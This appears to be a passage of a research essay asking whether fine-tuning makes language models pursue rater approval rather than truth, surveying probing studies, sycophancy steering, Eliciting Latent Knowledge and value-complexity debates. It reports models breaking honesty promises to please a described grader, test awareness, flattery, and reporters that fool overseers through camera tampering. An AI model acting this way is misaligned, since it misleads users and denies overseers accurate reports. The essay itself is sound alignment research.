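Language models may also acquire a preference for simplicity from their training text. *Think Big, Teach Small* (Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues, 2021) compared GPT-2 and GPT-3 with 30 people at guessing a rule from examples. Each rule was a short program that turned one string of binary digits into another. Learners first saw one to three examples, chosen so that the shortest program that fit them was the right answer. The largest GPT-3 did better on average than the people, and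 accuracy generally fell for both people and models as the programs got longer. In a larger test of GPT-3 with 300 rules, accuracy fell from 53 per cent for the shortest programs to 17 per cent for the longest. That pattern alone is weak evidence of a preference for simplicity, because longer programs would also be harder for a learner without one.

A cleaner test gives a model examples that fit two rules equally well. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (*In-Context Occam's Razor*, 2025) gave GPT-4 strings of bits whose labels matched both the first bit and the majority of three other bits. GPT-4 consistently used the simpler rule, copying the first bit. Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, also used the simplest explanation that fit the examples after training on a mixture of simple and complex patterns.

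Other recent results suggest that what counts as simple depends on the kind of problem. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models inferring a numerical function from examples favour rougher functions than people would expect, and that further training can change this. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, found that leading models could handle simple scenarios but struggled to produce good hypotheses in complicated ones.

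All of these tests put the examples in a prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave models the same information either in a prompt or through fine-tuning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. The models usually generalised more flexibly from the prompt, so GPT-4's preference for copying the first bit is only indirect evidence about what it would learn from fine-tuning.

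Studies of fine-tuning have found that the old shortcuts persist. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) describes models that judge one sentence to follow from another because the two share many words. By that rule, "the dog bit the man" implies "the man bit the dog". *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that models doing the same task were sensitive to a pattern in word frequency, and that fine-tuning on the task increased this sensitivity.

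### From word overlap to approval

These experiments support the modest claim about motives that when two concepts fit the ratings almost equally well, the pretrained model's representations can help determine which one training uses, even if the other fits slightly better. The experiments don't show which concept is easier to extract. If the medical chatbot can extract "what would help this patient" more readily than "what this rater believes", the same bias favours the intended value, so a "shortcut" isn't always undesirable. In the grammar experiments, contrary evidence pushed models towards the feature that the researchers wanted, whereas the rater's mistake about antibiotics pushes the chatbot away from the true answer.

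These findings are hard to extend to a model's motives. A model can detect the word "review" directly in a prompt, but it has to infer what a rater would think. Even if a classifier could easily read "the rater will like this" from the chatbot's internal activity, that would show only that the chatbot had the concept, not that the concept influenced its answers. Approval and the intended value also overlap. To predict what a well-informed rater will believe about chest pain, the chatbot needs most of the medical knowledge it would need to help the patient, so a researcher could not amplify the two signals separately.

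Some evidence suggests that abstract traits can act as shortcuts. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, and its answers on unrelated political topics also moved to the right. They argue that this happens because questions about mortgages and pensions change the weights in many different directions, while the slant changes them in the same direction every time. They also argue that the slant produces larger changes because the pretrained model assigns it low probability. When they blocked changes along the dominant direction, the drift fell by more than half and the financial advice improved. They give the same explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely.

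On this account, a trait spreads because its effect on the weights is consistent and surprising, which is different from being easy to extract. Flattery might spread this way, since agreeing with people changes many answers similarly, while giving correct medical answers requires a different change for each illness. This is speculation, though, and both GPT-4o's flattery and a political slant may be only habits.

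Whether fine-tuning draws on existing concepts at all depends on the details of training. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyzes a simplified linear network and finds that the scale of the initial weights, both overall and from layer to layer, helps determine whether fine-tuning reuses pretrained features or learns new ones. There is no comparable theory for full-sized models. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) says that developers still match training methods to data largely by trial and error.

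A more direct test would make the approval concept easier or harder to extract before fine-tuning, then measure how many rating errors it takes to move a model away from the intended value. Li and colleagues used synthetic documents to change what a model learned from identical fine-tuning, and a similar method could be a starting point.

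## How predicting text builds models of the people who rate it

How easily a chatbot can extract "what this rater believes" depends on what it learned in pretraining. Learning to predict what people write teaches a model a good deal about them, so nobody has to teach it about raters deliberately.

### Why prediction rewards guessing the author

The loss that pretraining reduces is, for each token,

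−log₂ P(token | text so far)

or the number of bits by which the token surprised the network. Suppose half the people on a health forum believe that antibiotics cure colds and recommend them nine times out of ten, while the other half recommend them one time in ten. A network that ignores who is writing can do no better than a 50 per cent guess, which costs 1 bit each time. If earlier sentences reveal which half the writer belongs to, the average cost falls to 0.47 bits. Gradient descent therefore strengthens any computation that picks up a writer's beliefs from clues such as a mention of a nursing degree. In general,

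P(token | text) = sum over authors of P(author | text) × P(token | author, text)

A network needn't carry out this sum explicitly, but to predict equally well it has to use the same information about the author.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article had a single, unidentified author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles, then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the type of author from the network's internal activity. The probe was 98 per cent accurate at the fifth token of a new article. The network also used this information when it wrote. When Andreas set its starting state to its average for the first type of author, 89 per cent of the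 statements it wrote came from that author's set.

Andreas describes a similar result with real text, from a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The activity of a single unit predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a rating was good or bad, and holding that unit at its highest or lowest value controlled whether the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. Andreas stresses that such experiments find only narrow aspects of belief and intention that are useful for particular tasks, not a general-purpose representation of what people think.

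### What a character believes, and who the user is

A network that models a rater who is wrong about colds has to keep the rater's belief separate from the fact. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for this separation in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers trained probes on the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, to detect whether a statement about the milk was true and whether Noor believed it.

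Many heads encoded the truth. Most did no better than chance on Noor's belief, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy. The researchers then pushed the model's activity in the direction that represented "Noor believes this and it is false". This raised accuracy on questions about characters with false beliefs from 33 to 66 per cent, while pushes in random directions left it at 33. It also lowered accuracy on questions about characters with true beliefs from 95 to 85 per cent.

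Later work extends the finding to models that process images and video. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that many attention heads encode the main character's beliefs in a simple grid world. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) again finds that the heads most sensitive to theory-of-mind tasks are in the middle layers.

A chatbot can represent its user as well as characters in a story. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated thousands of conversations with imaginary users and trained probes to read four user traits from LLaMa2Chat-13B's internal activations: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. When they appended a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", the best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. Without that prompt, probes that read the end of the user's last message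 reached 91 to 96 per cent. The model was therefore representing these traits while it prepared to answer an ordinary question, which matters if training can only strengthen connections from active concepts.

Chen and colleagues found that changing the model's representation of the user changed its answers. For each trait, they asked 30 questions and steered the model towards one kind of user and then another. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the users in 93 to 100 per cent of cases. The chatbot had earlier suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there weren't any. The probes were less accurate with real people. In conversations with 19 volunteers, most of them students or researchers, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time after six turns.

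*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* examines a concept closer to "what this person wants to hear" than age and education, which are still far from it.

In that 2026 paper, researchers found directions inside two chat models that control how often the models agree with a user who is wrong about a fact or who has stated an opinion. In Gemma-3-12B, steering moved the rate of agreement between 63 and 82 per cent, and a direction found with one kind of question worked about as well on the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed agreement by 22 percentage points on facts and 59 on opinions, but using each direction on the other kind of question cut the effects to 11 and 19 points. A single concept of the user's approval ought to affect both kinds of agreement, which fits Gemma's results better than Llama's. In Llama, agreeing on facts and agreeing on opinions look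 more like two partly separate habits.

These chat models had all been fine-tuned, so the probes can't show how much of the representation came from pretraining. The encyclopedia and Amazon review networks were trained only to predict text.

### Raters in the training text

Reviews are the best-studied example of judgements on the web, but the unit that tracked sentiment was detecting an opinion the reviewer had already begun to express. An approval concept has to let a network predict the verdict from the thing being judged. Predicting the vote count that follows a forum comment is closer to this, as is predicting the examiner's remarks and mark that follow an exam answer. To predict the mark, a network must represent what the examiner was looking for, including any mistakes in the marking scheme. This claim about votes and marks is inferred from how prediction works, and the experiment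 on reviews supports it only indirectly.

Training text also describes how people train AI. For example, the InstructGPT paper describes how contractors ranked the model's answers, and a model can learn this if its pretraining data includes the paper. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how such descriptions affect models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They generated thousands of memos, news articles and papers about what an automated grader at OpenAI supposedly rewards and what the company's leaders supposedly prefer. They then trained models to predict these documents token by token, as in pretraining. The documents described the preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so that the models would have no behaviour to copy.

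One test made a model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and completing a coding task. The model was a late checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of OpenAI's o3, from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Learning to predict documents about a grader changed what the model did, without any new ratings. It broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leaders preferred honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when those preferences were reversed.

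Højmark and colleagues argue that the user, the grader and the developer are natural abstractions, which there is strong reason for any capable model to represent. Their early trials also showed that a model can link these parties closely. Documents about one party's preferences changed behaviour by about the same amount whichever party they described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leaders must endorse the law, and adopted the style.

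Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues relay Anthropic's finding that about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of grader awareness, although the prompt never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the representation of the grader changed behaviour and lowered the training reward. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a similar experiment, in which steering a model away from the idea of automated grading made it more likely to play a game fairly and to give a better answer that would score lower. Steering towards the idea made the model think more about cheating but not cheat more.

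### Why approval might be the easiest concept to use

Together, these findings suggest how fine-tuning could lead the medical chatbot to choose answers for approval rather than truth. Before the first ratings arrive, the chatbot can already infer what people believe and enjoy reading, and it can apply this ability to the rater. A prediction of the rater's opinion also fits the ratings slightly better than the truth does, so fine-tuning may only have to connect that prediction to the choice of answer.

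Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, expects a highly capable model to know its raters very well. Her essay imagines Alex, a model trained largely on human feedback that can do scientific research on its own. She compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect grades, or a law-firm associate who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who makes partner. Alex would learn much of this from training, since every rating carries information about what people look for, what they fail to understand and their biases. Developers would add to this knowledge, because an assistant is more useful if it understands its situation, and a model that can automate AI research has to understand how such training works.

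In 2022, as Cotra noted, GPT-3 couldn't consistently predict text that described its own design and training. Recent models often show in their answers that they have recognised a test. For *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.4 score 3,000 answers from each of ten models for signs of this, from 0 to 100. The scores clustered around 0 and 98, and for fine-tuned versions of the open model Olmo 3 most were at the high end. (The instructions told GPT-5.4 that the answers came from an evaluation, which may have pushed the scores up.)

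Some people have suggested to Cotra that honesty might be an especially natural strategy for a network to learn, even if manipulating raters scored somewhat higher. She isn't persuaded, because she thinks it would be risky to count on training that is powerful enough to produce Alex but too weak to find a strategy that reliably scores higher. But her argument is about what training rewards in the long run, in a model far more capable than the chatbot in the example. It gives less reason to think that approval comes first when the scores are nearly tied.

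### Knowing what the boss wants

A language model that learns to represent mistaken raters by predicting text also learns to represent truthful people, such as doctors who are honest with their patients. Andreas cites an experiment with questions that people on the internet usually get wrong. A language model answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought carefully, and less than 20 per cent after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The prompts gave no help with the facts in the test questions. Predicting text had taught the model to imitate both careful experts and cranks, and fine-tuning might strengthen either.

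A network can model a person without that model controlling what the network does. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, the pessimist Doomimir uses this point to argue against hopes that a network will learn kindness from text. He says a network can predict a nice person without being nice, just as a person can predict a conversation in a bar without being drunk. He argues that training selects for whatever makes people press the thumbs-up button, and that a model of a nice person is merely useful for that. In his view, that model taking control of the network would be like your beliefs about what your boss wants taking over your brain.

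His opponent, Simplicia, answers that the analogy assumes a reasoner that already has its own goals and consults its model of people to achieve them. She says a language model has no such reasoner behind it: "The model is the model." Doomimir replies that this is true only for now. He expects any system that does powerful intellectual work to rely on general-purpose search, which can be directed at different goals and so needs something like a slot for a goal.

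The boss analogy also weakens the case for approval, since an employee can know exactly what the boss wants and do something else. Doomimir can say that ratings reward pleasing the rater, but the chatbot's ratings reward helping the patient almost as much.

The o3 experiment supports the distinction between knowing what a grader rewards and aiming for it. Højmark and colleagues gave the same kinds of documents to an earlier checkpoint from the same run. It broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when it had learned the opposite. The gap was 16 percentage points, compared with 78 for the late checkpoint. Similar knowledge about the grader therefore had much less influence before the additional reinforcement learning, although the early checkpoint may also have been worse at recalling the documents. Both sets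 of documents made it break fewer promises than before, and the researchers suspect this is because they made honesty more salient.

It's also unclear whether a rater's opinion is easier to extract than the truth. In Mistral, far more attention heads encoded what was in the milk jug than what Noor thought was in it. If the medical chatbot is similar, the bias towards extractable features would favour the truth. But Mistral was poor at reasoning about false beliefs. It scored 33 per cent without steering on the kind of question where GPT-4 scored 98, so in more capable models a mistaken belief may be nearly as easy to use as the truth.

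## When copying a judge is simpler than reporting the truth

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, used a problem about guarding a diamond to ask whether training would favour the truth over a judge's opinion if the judge never made a mistake. Latent knowledge is what a network has worked out but does not show in its output. The problem is to train the network to report this knowledge, even when no person could check the answer.

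### The vault and the diamond

An AI system controls the doors, locks and other machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. One of its networks, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people like best. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would look fine, but to predict it, the predictor must represent in some form that the picture is there.

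The owners therefore add a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully when people can't be sure.

At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. To describe them, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a web of variables linked by probabilities. The direct translator finds the predictor's variables for the diamond's location and converts them into human terms. The human simulator takes only the predicted footage, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and gives that as its answer. If the thief has left a picture, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". The training data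 contain no such case, because nobody could label it correctly. (Wrong labels would favour the simulator, just as the rater's mistake about colds favours approval.)

### What each reporter costs

Suppose training penalises complexity, and so favours whichever reporter takes fewer bits to specify. The simulator has to include a person's whole model of the world and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. The translator only has to define the questions' concepts in the predictor's terms. That seems to take far fewer bits, so the penalty ought to favour the translator.

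The counterexample is a very large predictor. Let H be the number of bits needed to specify the human's model, N the size of the predictor, and T(N) the number of bits needed to translate from it. Leaving out small costs,

cost of the simulator = H

cost of the translator = T(N)

H doesn't depend on the predictor, but T(N) may grow with the predictor's size. A predictor that represents the world as solid objects needs only a short definition of "person". The definition is longer if the predictor represents molecules, and gets longer with each further layer, from atoms to fields. The crossover comes at the size where T(N) = H. The table uses invented numbers, with H at 10 million bits and T(N) at one bit for every 100 bits of predictor.

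| Size of predictor | Translator | Simulator | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million bits | 1 million bits | 10 million bits | Translator |
| 1 billion bits | 10 million bits | 10 million bits | Neither |
| 10 billion bits | 100 million bits | 10 million bits | Simulator |

With a small predictor, a preference for simplicity favours telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues work through a more precise case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while the people in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of moving objects. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, and the number of bits this takes grows in proportion to the object's size. The simulator uses the people's rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly, so it is shorter than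 the translator when objects are large enough.

However, this argument assumes that T(N) grows, which depends on how foreign the predictor's concepts are, and Christiano and colleagues concede that their example from physics is not very realistic. A network trained on human writing may use many human concepts, which would keep translation short. But a simulator could also reuse the network's model of people instead of specifying its own, which would shrink H too. Christiano and colleagues discuss this shortcut but concentrate on simulators that build their own model, because those would remain even if reuse were prevented. For a language model, the comparison may again be between two short pointers, here one to the truth and one to a person's opinion, and the size argument doesn't determine which is shorter.

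### Other penalties and their counterexamples

Penalising computation time looks more promising. The simulator has to reason through the human's model to answer even one question, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already computed. But lookups take longer in a larger predictor. With ten trillion variables, even a short step for each one takes a long time in total, whereas a simulator that could reason perfectly within the human's model would do the same amount of work whatever the predictor's size.

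Christiano and colleagues reply that perfect reasoning about the real world is not feasible. The simulator could always do better with more computation, and the translator avoids much of that computation by reusing the predictor's. They found this reply more hopeful than their answers to the other counterexamples. The approach works only if the training questions are hard enough for the extra reasoning to matter, but not hard in a way that defeats both reporters, as an encrypted message might. Translation would also have to save more time than any other change to the simulator.

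Developers could also penalize a reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads. The predictor computes where the diamond is on the way to computing the footage, so the translator can answer early, while the simulator has to wait for the footage. The counterexample is a thief who rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and then steals it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out whether the diamond will be stolen, so a reporter that answers as soon as it can will say that the diamond is safe.

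The translator also depends on the exact layout of one predictor. It might detect a diamond by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce nonsense with any other predictor. The simulator needs only the footage, so it works with many predictors, and developers could penalise it for that. A simulator could avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense answers if they didn't match. Memorising those details takes extra parameters, but not many if the predictor is simple to describe. For example, a predictor based on physics could have a few short laws and an enormous number of atoms, so a simulator could recognise it with few extra parameters even though translating it would be hard.

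A different way of scoring makes such checks unprofitable. Suppose the penalty counts logic gates, and subtracts the size of the smallest predictor with which the reporter would still work. Checking one more gate then adds a gate to the reporter and earns back only one. The translator earns credit for the whole predictor, and the simulator at most for the part that models people, so the translator wins when

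T(N) < H + size of the rest of the predictor

with everything measured in gates. This is easier to satisfy than T(N) < H, but it can still fail if translation is long and the predictor is compact, or if a reporter can recognise the predictor without examining most of it.

These counterexamples show only what could happen. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works however training shapes the network, so they rejected any proposal that had one plausible failure. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

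### Starting with a small predictor

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes the main ideas among 197 proposals submitted in early 2022, 32 of which won prizes. Some proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The footage can look the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen, and only the translator's answers would differ between the two cases. But a simulator could vary its answers too, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible.

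A more direct response to the size argument is to start training the reporter while the predictor is small and translation is simple. Developers would then enlarge the predictor in steps, penalising only the change to the reporter at each step. Updating a translator slightly should take fewer bits than replacing it with a simulator. The Alignment Research Center links this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because doing so requires only small updates.

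The counterexample is a predictor that acquires an entirely new way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking objects and later track cells as well. Translating from cells would require a large addition to the reporter, even if the predictor relied on them little at first, and adding a simulator of human judgement for that part could be simpler. The reporter might then give true answers about some things and copy human judgement about others. Ordinary fine-tuning lacks even the easy early stage, because the predictor is already at full size.

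*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy can guarantee an honest system if its feedback depends only on behaviour, even if all the feedback is correct. Training may instead produce a system that simulates the evaluation. In one of the paper's examples, an AI reads temperature, rainfall and wind measurements and answers questions about the weather. If the developers have no measurements of sunshine, they can't directly reward true answers about it. The theorem still allows a high probability of honesty. It also doesn't cover methods that examine a network's internal workings, as most of the penalties above would.

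### A way of answering, not a wish to please

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* describes the human simulator as a reporter that works out answers itself, much as a person would, instead of reading them from the predictor. The post argues that this reporter is not a flatterer. It fails on hard questions because it can't work them out, and it would fail in the same way if it aimed at the truth. The post suggests that with perfect labels, "figure out the answer" is a simpler objective than "predict what people think", since predicting people adds a step to the same reasoning.

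If the medical chatbot is a human simulator, it could say that antibiotics cure colds just by reproducing the rater's reasoning, without trying to please the rater. A chatbot motivated by approval might also flatter the rater or leave out evidence that would change their mind.

A simulator can still give a larger system the wrong motive. The vault's system chooses the actions that look best, and the owners want to use the reporter's answers to judge those actions. A translator would lead the system to favour actions that keep the diamond safe, but a simulator would lead it to favour actions that make people believe the diamond is safe, including tampering with the camera. Something similar could happen inside one network if one part evaluates possible answers by computing what a rater would believe and another part chooses the answer with the best evaluation. That network would have approval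 as a motive in the sense used here, although neither part would have it alone.

The simplicity comparison applies only partly to motives. It can help explain which concept a network uses to evaluate options, but not whether the network evaluates options and chooses among them in this way at all. Its most useful lesson is that the translator's advantage depends on how closely the network's concepts match human ones, which researchers can test.

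### Reading the truth from quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such a test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. For example, when the prompt for an addition problem mentioned Bob, the model accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

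The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal activity using only prompts with Alice. These prompts are ambiguous in the same way as the vault, because the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give. To see which of the two the probes had learned to track, the researchers applied them to prompts with Bob. In the middle layers, the probes mostly continued to track the truth. The best type closed 89 per cent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance, and 75 per cent when it was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's false output instead. A separate detector, given only Alice's easy questions for comparison, also distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's very reliably.

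A linear probe is about as simple as a reporter can be, so T(N) was small for these facts in these models. Probes also closed more of the gap in more capable models, whereas the size argument predicts that translation eventually gets harder. But the largest model had only 12 billion parameters, and the questions covered topics such as sums and capital cities, for which networks and people probably use similar concepts. The researchers had also trained the models to give the right answers to Alice, which may have made the truth easier to find. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the test on a different type of network and reports that probes trained on Alice's easy questions also worked on Bob's hard ones, though far from perfectly.

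A model can represent the truth of even simple statements differently in different layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements were nearly perfect on similar statements from the fourth layer onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they got almost all statements containing "not" backwards, and they recovered only in the middle layers. A reporter that read the early layers would need a second rule for negation.

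### When something else is more salient than the truth

Much recent work tries to extract knowledge from finished models instead of making training favour a translator. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both with black-box methods and by examining the model's internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal the model's knowledge.

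Other researchers try to get true answers from pretrained models without human labels for the task, which tests what is salient to a model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that looks for labels that are consistent and help predict one another. To show the method's limits, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The paper reports that the method failed in this case because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem pointed to the sun.

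Truth is presumably more familiar to a language model than this taste in poems, but methods for eliciting it may still find a more salient concept instead. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B before any fine-tuning. They prompted the model to sort political statements, which a fact-checking website had assessed, by either accuracy or political leaning. Most methods found the political leaning in both cases. They also took mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. This made the methods worse at finding the right solution, and it was more distracting than extra punctuation or a change of tense. Probes trained on true answers to easier questions were also unreliable.

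These results qualify the encouraging findings from the quirky models. A probe can find the truth when the training labels track it and few other distinctions compete with it. Without such labels, a pretrained model's most salient distinction may be whose side a statement is on or who agrees with it. If ratings did not settle which concept the chatbot learned, that would favour the approval concept. However, Canavan and colleagues tested only prompts and probes and did not train the model on ratings.

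Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to change which concept training uses by telling the model how good its judge is. Each training example includes a description of the judge, and after training the model receives a description of a better one. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar proposal in 2022 and objected that a model could learn how each described judge behaves, then respond badly to a description that no real judge could have matched.

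In one experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a model on political articles labelled by slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. When they asked it for unbiased writing, 65 per cent of its answers were even-handed, compared with 50 per cent for a model trained without labels. The figure for the original model was 82 per cent, so the labels prevented a little under half of the decline. In another experiment, a model checked whether a user's sums were correct, and the label gave the judge's suggestibility, meaning how much reward the model would get for agreeing with a wrong sum. When the label described a judge who could not be swayed, the model accepted wrong sums 22 per cent of the time on average, compared with 48 per cent without labels. In three of the nine training runs, the model kept its existing tendency to agree.

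The sums are a weak test of whether a model can go beyond its judges. For about half the range of labels used in training, rejecting a wrong sum already earned more reward than accepting it, so the model only had to continue that pattern. The articles are a better test, because every example had a slant and the model had to infer what unslanted writing would be like.

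## Whether pretrained models hold a concept of good separate from approval

Whether the diamond is in the vault doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Developers also want models to be kind, fair and useful, and these qualities are harder to separate from people's opinions of them. If a pretrained network has no concept of a good answer apart from its concept of an answer people approve of, fine-tuning can only connect behaviour to the concept of approval.

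### Why a predictive model might contain a simple concept of values

John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) begins with an imaginary model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model could predict everything they do, so it must contain all the information about their values, but no part of it represents those values. Anyone who wanted to use the values as a goal would first have to specify which patterns of molecules correspond to them, and Wentworth thinks this is the hard part.

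A simulation of every molecule in a forest likewise contains trees, but nothing in it represents the concept "tree". Trained networks of many designs do represent it, for example with a single neuron or a direction in the activity of a few neurons. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction. The exact position of each cell in a tree makes no predictable difference to anything far away, because noise in between wipes out its effects. A network with limited capacity therefore drops such details and keeps a summary of what does matter at a distance. Other networks and people arrive at much the same summary.

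Wentworth expects "human" to be a natural abstraction too, with values as one component of it, much as a branching pattern is one component of a tree. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would develop a simple representation of human values. Given such a representation, he thought fine-tuning had only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of producing an aligned system, partly because the ratings would have to be noisy enough to hide how people had produced them.

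A reply to the essay illustrates why a few examples might be enough to pick out a natural concept. Suppose someone who doesn't speak your language points to one power socket and then another. You will assume they mean sockets, not places to keep a screwdriver away from, although both ideas fit. Another reply argues in terms of description length that a model needs fewer labels to learn the rule if the right labels are short to describe given what the model already knows.

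Wentworth later distinguished the *inputs* to human values from the values themselves, which he said almost everyone he had talked to about the essay had failed to do. He is confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, because people care about things like trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields. He is much less sure about the values, which vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. He explained the 70 per cent as an estimate about the inputs, although the essay had referred to values, and raised it to at least 85. For the medical chatbot, "patient", "virus" and "recovery" are therefore probably easy concepts to find, but the right balance between comfort and frankness may not be.

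Approval also does well by Wentworth's test, because knowing whether someone liked an answer helps to predict what they will write next, whether they will come back and what they will tell their friends. Knowing whether the answer was good also helps to predict a lot if "good" means, for example, that a patient who followed it recovered. But if "good" means something beyond such effects and what anyone thinks of them, it is hard to say what text it would help to predict. The argument therefore supports concepts of particular goods, such as health, better than it supports a concept of goodness in general.

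### The dispute over complexity of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a device that produces whatever outcome its owner specifies. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the owner asks it to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new version of the wish leaves out something else the owner cares about, such as her health, her state of mind or perhaps the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

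Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article from a website about AI alignment, claims that an AI would need a large amount of information in its goals to do the right thing without observing people any further. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, friendship, freedom and adventure, which don't seem to reduce to one another. The article contrasts this with factual reasoning, which has a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simple and match the evidence. A system that learns this core from some questions can apply it to very different ones. If morality has no such core, a system that answers a varied set of moral questions well may still fail on the next one. The article suggests that an AI that seems to produce correct moral answers with no apparent source for them has more likely learned to say whatever makes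 its programmers trust it.

The article's claim is about descriptions that start from nothing, whereas a pretrained network already knows a lot about people. Matthew Barnett's post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) treats language models as evidence about how hard human values are to specify. Barnett distinguishes three tasks: understanding human values, specifying them as a function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is, and making an AI care about the result. He accepts that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute never expected advanced AI to have trouble understanding human values. But he argues that they did expect specifying them to be hard, and that GPT-4 could do this nearly as well as an average person. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. Barnett did not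 claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what a person would give a thumbs-up. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into what an AI *wants*, and having it in the AI's predictions isn't enough. In 2024 he added a note to the 2007 essay saying that it had never been about what an AI could understand.

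Others in the discussion restated the disagreement in terms of description length. "Ask GPT what's good" is a short instruction, so a goal may no longer need a long description to capture human values. One critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short. A defender of Barnett's view replied that a stranger would lack context, whereas an AI could use a language model's knowledge at every step of its reasoning. Another participant pointed out that a better world model makes *every* goal shorter to specify, including the bad ones, so the intended goal's description length matters only relative to those of its rivals.

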